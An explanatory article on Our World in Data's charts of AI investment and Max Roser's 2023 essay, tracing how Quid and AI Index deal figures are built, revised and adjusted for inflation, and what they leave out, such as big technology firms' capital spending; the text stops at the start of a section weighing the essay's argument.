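# Our World in Data's charts and essay on AI investment and resources

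## The essay, the charts and the organisations behind them

Our World in Data is a free, non-profit website that publishes charts and articles on large global problems, from poverty and disease to climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). Its AI section includes charts of yearly investment in AI companies. Max Roser, the site's founder, uses one of them in a short March 2023 essay, also in that section, to argue that AI will keep advancing quickly.

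The charts cover deals, such as venture capital rounds, takeovers and share sales. They leave out what a company spends on AI from its own budget, including researchers' salaries and data centres. Readers easily miss this, but by November 2026 Our World in Data had given most of the charts new titles that make it clearer.

According to Our World in Data's *About* page, researchers at the University of Oxford provide the site's scientific content, and the non-profit Global Change Data Lab owns and maintains the site. It has more than 14,000 interactive charts and data tools, and most of the data comes from other bodies, such as the World Bank. The organisation's *Board of Trustees* page lists its funding sources as grants and reader donations. Roser began the publication in 2011. He still edits it and is a professor of practice in global data analytics at Oxford, according to the site's staff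 list.

### Roser's essay

The title, *Artificial intelligence has advanced despite having few resources dedicated to its development*, followed by "now investments have increased substantially", gives most of the argument. AI grew steadily more powerful over decades in which few people worked on it and little money went into it. Both the workforce and the funding have since grown a great deal, so AI should keep advancing. Roser is fairly careful about how much weight he puts on this argument. In his last sentence he calls it "one reason" for his expectation, and he gives no dates or probabilities.

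The essay runs to about 400 words. It opens with a chart of corporate investment, which shows the AI Index's total for four kinds of deal involving AI companies. Four more charts follow, on research publications, conference attendance, demand for AI skills in the labour market, and new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada. Roser adds that researchers have begun to use AI to develop AI, and gives the example of neural architecture search, in which software looks for good neural network designs. A two-paragraph conclusion follows. The most closely argued passage is an endnote of about 260 words, which explains why his team uses US consumer prices to adjust the investment figures for inflation.

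Our World in Data dates the essay 29 March 2023. Roser revised it slightly in August 2024 because the source for one chart had stopped updating its data. He replaced that chart, which showed the share of computer science PhDs who specialised in AI, with the total number of AI PhD graduates. Little else changed, and the passage on investment is word for word the same in Our World in Data's earlier copy.

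In the second half of November 2026, Our World in Data still listed the essay on its AI topic page, *Artificial Intelligence*. The page's introduction still follows the essay's reasoning, citing past advances and recent increases in investment to conclude that "we should expect AI technology to become even more powerful and impactful".

The essay is best read as an early 2023 text with newer charts. Our World in Data updates most of its investment charts every April, and the corporate investment chart now runs to 2025, but Roser's sentence about it still reads: "Investments in 2021 were about 30-times larger than just eight years earlier." Similarly, "just a decade ago" meant 2013 when he wrote it, but a reader in late 2026 who takes it literally would think it meant 2016.

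### From Quid to the chart

The numbers in five of Our World in Data's six investment charts originally come from Quid, a data firm that older sources call NetBase Quid. Our World in Data does not collect deal data itself. Quid tracks more than eight million companies and updates its records weekly from Capital IQ and Crunchbase, two commercial databases of companies and deals. It identifies AI companies by searching for keywords in company descriptions and websites, according to the notes to Our World in Data's *Newly-funded artificial intelligence companies* (2025).

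Quid's totals then go into the AI Index, an annual statistical report on AI from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Our World in Data takes the totals from the report, converts dollar amounts into constant 2021 dollars and draws the charts. In a short post, *Investment in generative AI has surged recently*, the site says the data "is produced by Quid and made available through the AI Index Report".

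Stanford published the 2026 report on 13 April, Our World in Data retrieved it on 20 April, and the new series was in its database by 24 April, according to the record for Our World in Data's *Private investment in AI by region* (2026). The next update is due in April 2027. If Quid mislabels a company, the error will most likely carry through to the chart. Our World in Data can change the units, the title and the notes, and it warns in the notes that some misclassification is possible.

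The AI Index grew out of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, and the 2026 report is its ninth edition. Stanford HAI describes the Index as an independent initiative. Its steering committee is mostly academic but includes members from Anthropic, Google and Salesforce. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) argues in its introduction for neutral measurement because "much data is produced by organizations with a stake in the technology's success".

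Stanford HAI's *AI Index* page describes the Index's philanthropic support in general terms, and the 2026 report shows its supporting partners as logos, without a written list. Business Data Solutions' *AI Index* (2026), a set of third-party notes on the report, lists them as Google, the US National Science Foundation, OpenAI, Open Philanthropy, Quid and Infosys. The notes are a weak source for the full list, but there is firmer evidence for Open Philanthropy. The grant-maker recorded a grant of $78,000 in *Stanford University — AI Index* (2021), under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI.

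Quid certainly supplies data for the Index, since the 2026 report thanks it by name for doing so. The evidence that it is also a supporter is the third-party list and Quid's *2025 AI Index Report* (2025), a promotional page for the previous edition that includes the words "Developed in partnership with QUID". The firm that counts the deals therefore probably also helps to pay for the report. If the list is right, so does OpenAI, whose own funding rounds up to 2025 are the kind of deal the figures cover. This isn't evidence that the numbers are wrong, but "independent" is a better description of the Index's editors than of its sources of money and data.

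The sixth chart has a different source, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET compiles national figures on AI research, patents and private-market investment, and Our World in Data adds up the investment figures into regional and world totals. The company and deal data come from Crunchbase, according to Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026). Quid also draws on Crunchbase, so agreement between the two series is weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate counts would be.

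### What each chart measures

Private investment is outside funding for privately held AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. Corporate investment includes private investment as well as mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public offerings.

Suppose a venture capital fund buys $50 million of new shares in a private start-up that makes AI tools. That counts as private investment, and so as corporate investment too. A bigger firm then buys the whole start-up for $2 billion, which adds only to corporate investment. If the buyer then spends $5 billion on a data centre to run the start-up's models, neither figure changes.

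The table gives the six charts with their older and newer titles.

| What the chart covers | Older title | Newer title | Years | Last known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate investment, by type of deal | Annual global corporate investment in artificial intelligence, by type | Global external corporate deals involving AI companies, by type | 2013–2025 | Live in November 2026 |
| Private investment, by region | Annual private investment in artificial intelligence | External funding for privately held AI companies raising above $1.5 million | 2013–2025 | Data record current in August 2026 |
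| Private investment, by focus area | Annual private investment in artificial intelligence, by focus area | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Funding of generative AI companies | Global investment in generative AI | External funding for privately held generative AI companies | 2019–2025 | Updated in April 2026 |
| Number of newly funded AI companies | Annual number of newly-funded artificial intelligence companies | Newly-funded artificial intelligence companies | 2013–2025 | Apparently withdrawn by December 2026 |
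| CSET's series on private AI companies | Annual private investment in artificial intelligence (estimated) | External funding for privately held AI companies | 2016–2025 | Updated in April 2026 |

Our World in Data once had two corporate investment charts, one for the total and one by type, and an early list in its *All our related research and data* includes both. The web address of the total chart now opens the chart by type, *Global external corporate deals involving AI companies, by type* (2026). Readers can still get the total by adding up the four types.

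The regional chart has lines for China, Europe, the United States and the world. The focus-area chart splits private investment by field of business, such as health care or robotics. It is listed as a related chart beside an old copy of the corporate chart, Our World in Data's *Annual global corporate investment in artificial intelligence, by type*, but it is uncertain whether the focus-area chart is still live. Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held generative AI companies* (2026) covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and similar content.

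Unlike the other charts, Our World in Data's *Newly-funded artificial intelligence companies* (2026) counts firms rather than dollars. In April 2026 the site extended the chart to cover 2025 and scheduled another update for the following April. By early December the chart's address led to the general AI topic page instead. The site seems to have withdrawn the chart, though the reason is unclear.

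### What the new titles correct

Most of the renaming seems to date from the autumn of 2025. The generative AI chart still had its old title in the September copy (Our World in Data, 2025), but by 18 November it was called *External funding for privately held generative AI companies* (Our World in Data, 2025). The regional chart had been renamed by the next day, when the site archived it as *External funding for privately held AI companies raising above $1.5 million* (Our World in Data, 2025). CSET's chart kept its old name until at least late October 2025 and had been renamed by May 2026.

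Someone who saw a chart called "investment in artificial intelligence" could reasonably think it showed all the money the world was putting into AI. The word "investment" is even more misleading to economists, who ordinarily use it to mean spending on buildings and equipment, which these charts exclude. "External funding" makes clear that the money comes from outside the company, and "privately held" rules out the big listed technology firms as recipients. Those firms can still appear as investors. When one of them buys shares in a private AI start-up, CSET counts the purchase, but it does not count the budget of that firm's own AI laboratory.

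The change from "corporate investment" to "corporate deals" fixes a separate problem. The price paid in a takeover goes to the company's previous owners and may not fund any extra research. "Deals" is therefore a more accurate word for a total that combines takeovers with new funding for start-ups.

The notes to Our World in Data's *Annual private investment in artificial intelligence (estimated)* (2025) already listed company research budgets, government funding and data centres as exclusions. But few people read the notes under a chart, and screenshots usually leave them out. The warning is now in the title, so screenshots will include it.

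The new wording has its own faults. CSET's chart and the regional chart from Quid's data now have almost the same title but measure different things, because CSET includes mergers and acquisitions, which the AI Index excludes from private investment. CSET's title also no longer includes the word "estimated", although CSET still estimates the value of the around 40% of deals whose amounts are not public. The notes to the corporate deals chart describe the data as covering "only one form of financing". The same line appears with the private funding charts, but it makes little sense here, above a list of four types of deal.

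The older terms still appear outside the charts. Stanford's 2026 report uses "global corporate investment". Roser's essay, under the heading "Investments into AI", uses "corporate investment" in one paragraph and "private sector investment" in another to describe the same chart.

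## How the investment figures are made

In November 2025 Anysphere, the company behind the coding assistant Cursor, raised $2.3 billion. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites the round as an example of the year's very large deals. The round reaches Our World in Data's charts by a typical route. Capital IQ or Crunchbase records it, and Quid's keyword search identifies Anysphere as an AI company. Anysphere has raised far more than the $1.5 million threshold, so Quid includes the round and classifies it as private investment. The AI Index then adds the $2.3 billion to its 2025 totals for private and corporate investment. Our World in Data converts those totals into constant 2021 dollars, in which the round is worth about $1.9 billion.

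Some of these steps hardly affect the figures. The keyword search affects them a lot, and so does Quid's habit of revising past years.

### Finding the AI companies

Quid takes company records from Capital IQ by default and uses Crunchbase to fill gaps, mostly young start-ups and their early funding rounds. It searches for any of the keywords "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning". Kariuki (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, also describes a separate search for the generative AI figures, which uses the terms "generative AI", "gen AI" or "generative artificial intelligence".

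A search like this finds companies that mention AI, which is a much wider group than companies that develop it. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) lists the largest private AI investment of 2022 as $2.5 billion for GAC Aion, a Chinese maker of electric cars. Its lists of top deals also include a Colombian investment and insurance group and a Saudi food delivery company. Quid counts the full value of each deal, even if AI is only a small part of the business. The search can also miss companies that build AI but describe their work in other words.

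Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) reports that Quid kept the 7,000 most relevant companies out of 7,500 that had raised enough money. The 2023 edition repeats those numbers, but its counts of newly funded companies add up to more than 9,200 for the top 15 countries alone. The 7,000 and 7,500 figures are probably left over from the 2022 edition. Kariuki still mentions a 7,000-company limit, but only for Quid's visualisations, so the limit may never have affected the totals.

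### The four types of deal

Quid defines three of the types precisely. For public offerings the only definition comes from Our World in Data's notes.

| Type | Definition | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|
| Private investment | A company sells newly issued shares or debt to a selected investor or group of investors | The company |
| Minority stake | A buyer acquires less than 50% of the existing ownership of a company, division or product | The previous owners |
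| Merger or acquisition | A buyer acquires more than 50% of the existing ownership | The previous owners |
| Public offering | A company sells shares or other financial instruments to the public to raise capital | Mainly the company |

How Quid classifies a share purchase depends more on whether the shares are new than on the size of the stake. Suppose a fund buys 20% of an AI start-up. Quid counts this as a private investment if the start-up issues new shares, but as a minority stake if the fund buys existing shares from a founder, since the start-up then receives no money. A purchase of new shares can count as a private investment even if it gives the buyer control of the company.

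Readers of the charts can't see this distinction. Our World in Data defines a minority stake as ownership of less than half of a company's shares, which would also describe most venture capital rounds. Quid's definitions are more exact. The same three appear in every edition from the 2022 one to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), and in Kariuki's chapter a year later.

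Private investment also includes debt. If an AI company borrows by selling bonds privately to a few lenders, the figures can include that money along with venture capital, even though the company has to repay it.

### What the $1.5 million threshold applies to

Our World in Data and Stanford HAI word the $1.5 million threshold differently. In the notes to the corporate deals chart, Our World in Data defines private investment as "investment in AI companies of more than $1.5 million", which seems to apply the threshold to each deal. Stanford HAI applies it to companies, counting those that have received over $1.5 million in funding since 2013. Our World in Data used both versions on its page on newly funded companies, referring to companies that had raised the sum between 2013 and 2024 and also to companies that had received a single investment of that size.

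A start-up might raise $1 million in 2019 and $2 million in 2021. If the threshold applies to companies, both rounds count, for a total of $3 million. If it applies to deals, only the $2 million round counts.

The company version is very likely right. It's the wording in Quid's method notes, the source closest to the people doing the counting, and some form of it appears in every edition from 2022 to 2026. The choice between versions makes little difference to the dollar totals. Quid counted 4,464 private deals of under $50 million in 2025. Even if all of them had been below $1.5 million, removing them would have taken less than $7 billion, or about 2%, off the $344.7 billion total. The choice could matter more for the count of newly funded companies, because a tiny company adds as much to it as a huge one.

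It's also unclear whether the threshold applies to all corporate investment. In its notes, Quid states the threshold only for the private investment charts. But the private part of the corporate total always equals the separate private investment figure, so Quid seems to use the same set of private deals for both.

The $1.5 million threshold isn't adjusted for inflation. In 2013, $1.5 million bought as much as about $2.1 million did in 2025, so the test has become slightly easier to pass.

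### Listed companies are not really excluded

The notes to the corporate deals chart also state that "publicly traded companies, including large tech firms, are excluded", although public offerings are one of the four types. The two can be reconciled, because Quid's method notes refer specifically to initial public offerings, and a company is privately held until then.

Takeovers are harder to explain. The largest AI deal of 2022 in Stanford HAI's 2023 edition is Microsoft's $19.8 billion purchase of Nuance Communications, a speech recognition company whose shares traded on the Nasdaq until the deal closed in March 2022. The next four takeovers on the list were of Citrix, Avast, AspenTech and Vivint Smart Home, all of which also had listed shares when the buyers agreed the deals. Together the five takeovers come to $56.9 billion, or 30% of that edition's corporate investment total for 2022.

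Quid doesn't appear to have removed these deals since. Its figure for mergers and acquisitions in 2022 has risen to $121.4 billion in the 2026 edition. Its database covers both listed and private companies, and Our World in Data's *Global total private investment in AI* (2025) repeats a source description that includes both.

So the note is accurate only if it refers to what listed companies spend from their own budgets, because the data includes some listed companies' shares.

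### Adjusting for inflation

The AI Index publishes its totals in current dollars, meaning the dollars that people paid at the time. Our World in Data adjusts them using the US Consumer Price Index (CPI), which tracks the price of a broad basket of household goods and services:

amount in 2021 dollars = amount in current dollars × (CPI in 2021 ÷ CPI in the year of the deal)

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the index monthly, and Our World in Data uses the average for each year. That average was 232.957 in 2013, 270.970 in 2021 and about 322 in 2025. The corporate investment totals for the first and last years on the chart therefore become:

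- 2013: $14.57 billion × 270.970 ÷ 232.957 = $16.9 billion
- 2025: $581.69 billion × 270.970 ÷ 322 = about $490 billion

Corporate investment rose fortyfold in current dollars, which is the figure Stanford HAI gives, and about 29-fold in constant dollars. The two figures differ because consumer prices rose 38% over the twelve years. Using 2025 dollars instead of 2021 dollars would raise every point on the chart but not change the 29-fold rise.

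The two publishers give the same total for 2025 in different units, one as $582 billion and the other as $490 billion.

The figures for spending on AI companies are adjusted for inflation using consumer prices, such as those of groceries and rent. Roser writes in the essay's endnote that his team debated this choice "at some length". Ideally they would have used an index of the prices of what AI companies buy, such as computing power and researchers' time. Dividing spending by such an index would show how much AI development the money paid for, which economists call a volume measure, but no comprehensive index of that kind exists. Adjusting by consumer prices instead shows how large the investments are "relative to whatever else these sums of money could have purchased", in the words of Our World in Data's *Global corporate investment in AI* (2026). Economists call this the opportunity cost.

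If the cost of training a particular AI system halved while funding stayed flat in constant dollars, the chart would show no change, though developers could train twice as many such systems. Roser notes in the endnote that training has become much cheaper, so in that respect the chart understates how much more AI work the money can buy. Rising pay for researchers would have the opposite effect. This reasoning barely applies to takeovers, because the buyer pays for ownership of an existing company.

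Using consumer prices to adjust for inflation seems reasonable given the alternatives. Current dollars would overstate the growth, and an improvised AI price index would probably introduce larger errors than it removed. But a 29-fold rise in constant dollars doesn't mean that AI research grew 29-fold.

### Why past years keep changing

Each edition of the AI Index contains the whole series from 2013, and the figure for a past year can differ a lot between editions. The table shows how the figures for 2021 changed. All columns except the last two are in billions of current dollars.

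| Edition | Private investment, 2021 | Corporate investment, 2021 | Corporate investment, 2013 | Rise in corporate investment, 2013–2021, current dollars | Same rise, constant dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 93.5 | 176.5 | 5.2 (probably) | 34-fold | 29-fold |
| 2023 | 125.4 | 276.1 | 14.6 | 19-fold | 16-fold |
| 2025 and 2026 | 145.4 | 360.7 | 14.6 | 25-fold | 21-fold |

Revisions have doubled Stanford HAI's figure for corporate investment in 2021 since it was first published. Stanford HAI explains that Quid "continuously broadens the set of companies for which it tracks data", which raises the totals for some past years. Quid's database grew from over six million company profiles in the 2022 edition to over eight million in the next edition.

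That is probably the main reason, but it may not be the only one, because the editions also date some deals differently. Stanford HAI's 2022 edition puts the purchases of Nuance and Avast in 2021, but the 2023 edition puts both in 2022. Microsoft announced the Nuance deal in April 2021 and completed it the following March, so either year is defensible. If Quid moved the two deals rather than counting them twice, it took $27.8 billion out of 2021. The total for that year still rose by almost $100 billion, so Quid must have found more than $127 billion of other deals.

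The keyword search could add to the effect. If Quid searches companies' latest descriptions, a software firm that starts calling itself an AI company in 2024 may bring its 2021 funding round into the series.

The revisions are also uneven. The totals for 2013 to 2018 are identical, to the nearest $10 million, in the 2023, 2025 and 2026 editions. Across those editions, the total for 2020 rose by 51%, from $146.7 billion to $221.9 billion, and the total for 2022 rose by 34%. A wider search would normally find at least a few more deals from earlier years, even though some of the newly added companies are doubtless too young to have had deals before 2019. It looks as if Quid or the AI Index has stopped recalculating the totals for those earlier years. If so, the fortyfold rise is based on a 2013 figure from a narrower search and a 2025 figure from a wider one, and it overstates the growth by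 an unknown amount.

Revisions have changed the size of the totals much more than their year-to-year pattern. The fall in corporate investment from 2021 to 2022 was 31% in the 2023 edition and is 30% in the 2026 edition, though both years' totals are now much higher. Counts of newly funded AI companies have been less consistent between editions. The 2022 edition reported 746 for 2021 and described this as the third year of a decline. A year later the figure for 2021 was 1,669, which leaves the decline in doubt.

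The only corporate total that changed between the 2025 and 2026 editions was the one for 2024, which rose from $252.3 billion to $253.0 billion. The new figure for 2025 may be just as stable, but the earlier revisions to the 2021 and 2022 figures are a reason to treat it as provisional. Comparisons between years are also more reliable within a single edition, because across editions some of the apparent growth may come from Quid's wider search.

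### Checking the "30-times" claim

Roser used one edition to calculate that investment rose roughly 30-fold from 2013 to 2021, but his figure now appears beside a chart built from another edition.

He almost certainly used the 2022 edition. Two weeks after the essay came out, Diaz (2023), a journalist at Quartz, was still describing the 2023 edition as a new report. The 2022 edition's figures also fit "about 30-times" better. They are $176.47 billion for 2021 and apparently $5.23 billion for 2013, which becomes $6.08 billion after adjustment for inflation, so the rise is 29-fold. The 2023 edition's figures would have given him a rise of only 16-fold.

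So the claim was accurate when Roser wrote it but out of date within weeks. The ratio of 2021 to 2013 investment fell sharply because the 2023 edition nearly tripled the 2013 figure but raised the 2021 figure by only 56%. Later editions raised the 2021 figure again and left the 2013 figure unchanged, so the ratio partly recovered. In the 2026 edition, corporate investment in 2021 was 25 times its 2013 level in current dollars and 21 times in the constant dollars that the chart uses. The sentence would need to read "about 21 times" to match the chart now beside it.

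## What the charts show and what they leave out

The chart beside Roser's sentence now extends to 2025. After 2021, corporate investment fell by almost half and then nearly tripled. The figures below, from Stanford HAI's 2026 edition, are in current dollars, while Our World in Data's charts use constant dollars.

### Deals from 2013 to 2025

Corporate investment rose from $14.57 billion in 2013 to $103.27 billion in 2019, then more than doubled in one year to $221.87 billion. The table gives the years since, in billions of current dollars. The column for minority stakes and public offerings is each total minus the other two types.

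| Year | Private investment | Mergers and acquisitions | Minority stakes and public offerings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 145.40 | 175.36 | 39.97 | 360.73 |
| 2022 | 113.01 | 121.39 | 18.85 | 253.25 |
| 2023 | 104.34 | 82.26 | 14.40 | 201.00 |
| 2024 | 151.48 | 92.19 | 9.35 | 253.02 |
| 2025 | 344.66 | 214.44 | 22.59 | 581.69 |

Spending on takeovers fell by $93 billion in the two years after 2021, accounting for 58% of the decline in total investment. Private investment fell by $41 billion over the same period. By 2024, private investment had recovered to slightly above its 2021 level, but total investment was still 30% below its 2021 level.

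All three columns then more than doubled in 2025. The total ended 61% above the 2021 peak, or about 36% above it in constant dollars. Private investment was the largest type, at 59% of the total, but it grew the slowest of the three columns. It rose by 127.5%, compared with 132.6% for mergers and acquisitions and about 142% for the two smaller types together. Stanford HAI mistakenly lists among its highlights that private investment "grew fastest", although the same chapter includes the higher figure for mergers and acquisitions.

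### Where the private money went

Companies in the United States received $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025, or 83% of the world total. Europe received $20.9 billion, China $12.4 billion, and the rest of the world about $25 billion.

The American lead used to be much smaller. From 2013 to 2025, US companies raised 5.7 times as much as Chinese ones, but in 2025 alone they raised 23 times as much. US private investment grew by 160% that year, compared with 32% in China, 7% in Europe, and about 41% across all countries outside the United States. Quid places $218 billion of the US investment in California, though its state-level data is incomplete.

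Newly funded AI companies are spread more evenly across regions than the money is. The United States had 1,953 of the 3,499 in 2025, or 56%. Europe had 639, or 18%, but only 6% of the money.

The largest share by focus area, $143.2 billion, went to a category that Quid calls "AI infrastructure/models/research/governance". Data management and processing was second at $31.6 billion, followed by the Internet of Things (networked devices and sensors) at $14.6 billion and medical and healthcare companies at $11.8 billion. Robotics received $7.8 billion. The 25 areas on the chart add up to about $309 billion, which leaves out roughly a tenth of private investment.

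The $143.2 billion covers more than AI research, although the label includes the word "research". The category combines companies that run computing infrastructure with companies that build models, and research is only one of its four parts. Quid also sorts funding by the recipient's line of business, which doesn't show how the recipient spent the money. A model developer may spend a funding round on experiments, sales staff, or the computing power needed to answer customers' questions. Stanford HAI advises against using the category as a precise measure of any of its parts.

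Generative AI companies raised $170.9 billion, almost half of all private investment in AI and more than three times what they raised in 2024. About 96% of this money went to US companies. The total includes companies from more than one focus area. It is larger than the total for the biggest area, so at least $27 billion must have gone to companies that Quid classifies outside that area.

### A few very large deals

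Quid recorded 5,505 private investment deals in 2025, up from 3,538 the year before. The great majority were for less than $50 million. Only 28 were for more than $1 billion, compared with 15 in 2024.

Stanford HAI doesn't publish the total value of those 28 deals, but its list of the year's events is enough to estimate a minimum. OpenAI raised $40 billion, Anthropic $13 billion, Anysphere $2.3 billion and Thinking Machines Lab $2 billion. If Quid counted those four rounds in full and each of the other 24 deals was just above $1 billion, the total is $81 billion. About half a percent of the deals would then account for 24% of private investment, and their true share is probably a good deal higher.

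OpenAI's round alone was larger than all private investment in Europe and China combined. Our World in Data warns in its notes that single large deals can cause spikes, but even without this one, private investment in 2025 would have been about $305 billion, twice the 2024 figure. Because so much of the money went to one company, the number of deals, which rose by 56%, is a better guide than the dollar total to how a typical AI start-up is doing.

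### Deals with no published price

Many companies announce a funding round without saying how much they raised. Quid appears to count these deals but add nothing to the total for them. Stanford HAI gives the average private deal in 2025 as $66.5 million, which matches the $344.66 billion total divided by the 5,181 deals of disclosed size. Including the 324 deals of undisclosed size, for a count of 5,505, would lower the average to $62.6 million.

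If the undisclosed deals were average in size, they would add about $22 billion, or 6%. The real figure is probably smaller, because very large rounds tend to become public.

Our World in Data explains that CSET instead estimates the missing amounts from comparable deals. The undisclosed share is around 40% in CSET's data but only 6% in Quid's for 2025. Part of the gap is probably because CSET includes takeovers, whose prices buyers often keep private. Quid's $1.5 million threshold may explain more of it. A start-up that has never disclosed the size of a round can't be shown to have passed the threshold, so Quid may leave it out. If so, Quid misses more than the 324 deals suggest.

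The two series should give different totals even if neither is wrong. Since CSET includes takeovers, its nearest equivalent in Quid's data is private investment plus mergers and acquisitions, which came to $559.1 billion in 2025. The match is still loose because Quid's figure includes some debt and some purchases of listed companies, while CSET counts only equity deals in privately held ones. CSET's figures for the latest years are also incomplete because its data lags, so a dip at the end of its line may later disappear.

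### What large technology companies spend

The biggest omission from both series is capital expenditure, a company's spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $416 billion in 2025, up 66% from 2024, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. That is about a fifth more than all the private investment Quid found worldwide.

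Totals like these depend on the definition used. Some companies include finance leases and others don't. Under these leases, a company pays for equipment over several years, much as if it had bought it on credit. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* counts both cash spending and new finance leases, taken directly from company filings. On that basis, Epoch AI found that the same four companies and Oracle spent nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025.

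Stanford HAI also discusses capital expenditure, but its figure for Google is wrong. The 2026 edition has the company "reporting more than $150 billion" in 2025. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported $91.4 billion in its *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026), a filing required by US regulators, up from $52.5 billion in 2024. Its chief financial officer gave analysts the same 2025 figure in Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*. It's unclear where the higher figure came from, but it may be a forecast, since the axis of the accompanying chart runs to 2026.

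Spending has risen sharply again this year. The investor and blogger Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up over $515 billion for the four companies in the first nine months of 2026, including a record $210 billion in the third quarter. For the full year the companies' own guidance comes to between $720 billion and $740 billion:

| Company | Capital expenditure expected for 2026 |
|---|---|
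| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |

Capital expenditure also moved differently from deals. Corporate investment fell by 44% between 2021 and 2023. Over the same period, capital expenditure by the largest data-centre operators rose from $131 billion to $154 billion, after reaching $159 billion in 2022, according to *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, a series from the asset manager Vanguard. The deal chart alone shows a slump and leaves out that the companies building most of the computing capacity were spending more than in 2021.

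Those companies also own most of the hardware. Epoch AI's *hyperscalers control most compute* uses data on AI chip purchases to estimate that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Capital expenditure is too broad a measure of AI spending because it includes spending on other things. Amazon's total covers warehouses, delivery vehicles and satellites, and its cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Cloud data centres also do plenty of computing unrelated to AI. Alphabet's spending is more clearly tied to AI, since the company attributes the vast majority of its recent spending to technical infrastructure that supports its AI investments.

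It is also too narrow in one respect, because rented data centres add computing capacity without appearing as a purchase. At the end of 2025, Alphabet had signed leases, mostly for data centres, that had not yet begun and would cost it $58.5 billion over the coming years.

The charts leave out money that already-listed companies raise from outsiders, though the phrase "external funding" in the newer chart titles might suggest otherwise. Quid's public offerings category covers only initial offerings, so it excludes share sales by companies that are already public. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's third-quarter capital expenditure of $51.4 billion was 121% of the cash its operations brought in, and that the company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes.

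### Research budgets and state money

Researchers' salaries are mostly an operating cost, so capital expenditure figures mostly exclude them too. Alphabet spent $61.1 billion on research and development in 2025, up from $49.3 billion in 2024. That total covers work ranging from search to self-driving cars, and includes most of a $2.1 billion pay charge linked to the rising value of Waymo, its driverless taxi company.

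The same filing includes a smaller figure that is closer to Alphabet's spending on AI research. Alphabet reports an operating loss of $16.8 billion for "Alphabet-level activities", up from $10.5 billion in 2024, and describes it as primarily the cost of shared AI research and development. The figure is inexact because it includes some other costs and omits AI work that Alphabet charges to its individual businesses. Still, Alphabet's shared AI research probably cost more in 2025 than all the private investment in Chinese AI companies that Quid recorded.

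For China, state money is probably the more serious gap. Government guidance funds, which the Chinese state sets up to earn returns and advance its industrial priorities, put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, out of $912 billion across all industries, according to Stanford HAI. Quid's figure for private investment in Chinese AI companies is $131.8 billion for 2013 to 2025. The two figures cover different periods, and the state figure can't be added to a single year's total because it spans more than two decades. But state funding does make the 23-to-1 ratio between American and Chinese private investment a poor measure of the two countries' total resources.

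Public spending elsewhere looks small in comparison. Stanford HAI traces about $20.4 billion of US federal grants, contracts and similar agreements for AI between 2013 and 2024, including $5.9 billion in 2024, about 5% of US private investment that year. For European countries it finds $3.7 billion of contracts over the same period, but this excludes grants, which make up more than three-quarters of the US figure. European contract records also often give an agreement's maximum value rather than what the government eventually paid.

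Adding all these sums to the deal totals would count some money several times. AI start-ups spend much of what they raise on renting computing power, and the cloud companies use their income to build more data centres. A dollar of venture capital can therefore be counted again as capital expenditure. Alphabet's research budget also includes depreciation, the gradual write-off of equipment that the company already counted as capital expenditure when it bought it.

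Internal and external money can be hard to separate. In February 2026 Waymo announced a $16 billion investment round, with a large majority of the money coming from its parent company, Alphabet. If Quid counts the whole round as private investment, next year's chart will include billions of dollars that a listed technology company invested in its own subsidiary.

### Why takeovers are not new resources

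The charts leave out a great deal of AI spending, but the corporate investment total also includes takeovers, and that money may never pay for any AI work. The buyer pays the target's previous owners, so the sale itself adds no engineers or computers and need not change the target's bank balance.

In 2025, Alphabet agreed to buy Wiz, a cloud security company, for $32 billion, more than a third of what it spent that year on data centres, servers and other long-lived assets. The purchase transfers an existing business from one set of shareholders to another, while the same money spent on servers would have given Alphabet a huge amount of extra computing power. Alphabet expected to complete the purchase in 2026, so the deal could fall in the total for 2025 or 2026, depending on how Quid dates it.

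Takeovers can still increase the resources for AI indirectly. A rich buyer may give the acquired team a larger budget, and the sellers may put their gains into new start-ups. Investors also fund young companies partly because they hope for a profitable sale. But none of these effects has to equal the purchase price, and any new funding would show up separately, as later private investment or in the buyer's spending.

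The corporate investment total can also count the same money twice. In 2025 OpenAI raised $40 billion and agreed to buy io, a hardware start-up, for $6.5 billion. If a company pays for such a purchase with money it has just raised, the total includes those dollars twice. If it pays in its own shares, the total rises by the full price even though no cash has moved.

Money spent on minority stakes, as Quid defines them, also goes to existing owners, so only private investment and public offerings mainly bring money into AI companies. Together, these two types came to at most $185 billion in 2021, or 51% of corporate investment, and at most $367 billion in 2025, or 63%. Leaving out takeovers makes the totals much smaller but the recent growth faster. Corporate investment in 2025 was 1.6 times its 2021 level, while private investment was 2.4 times its 2021 level.

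Private investment is the better series for measuring how much new money AI companies are receiving, but it misses some transactions. In July 2025 Google hired key staff from Windsurf, a start-up that makes AI coding tools, and agreed to pay $2.4 billion in licence fees for some of its technology. Google bought no shares, so the payment fits none of Quid's four types, even though the deal's effect was close to that of a takeover.

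## Whether the essay's argument holds

Roser's reasoning has four steps:

1. AI became much more powerful while it had little money and few researchers.
2. Both have since grown greatly.
3. More money and more researchers bring more progress.
4. AI should therefore keep developing rapidly.

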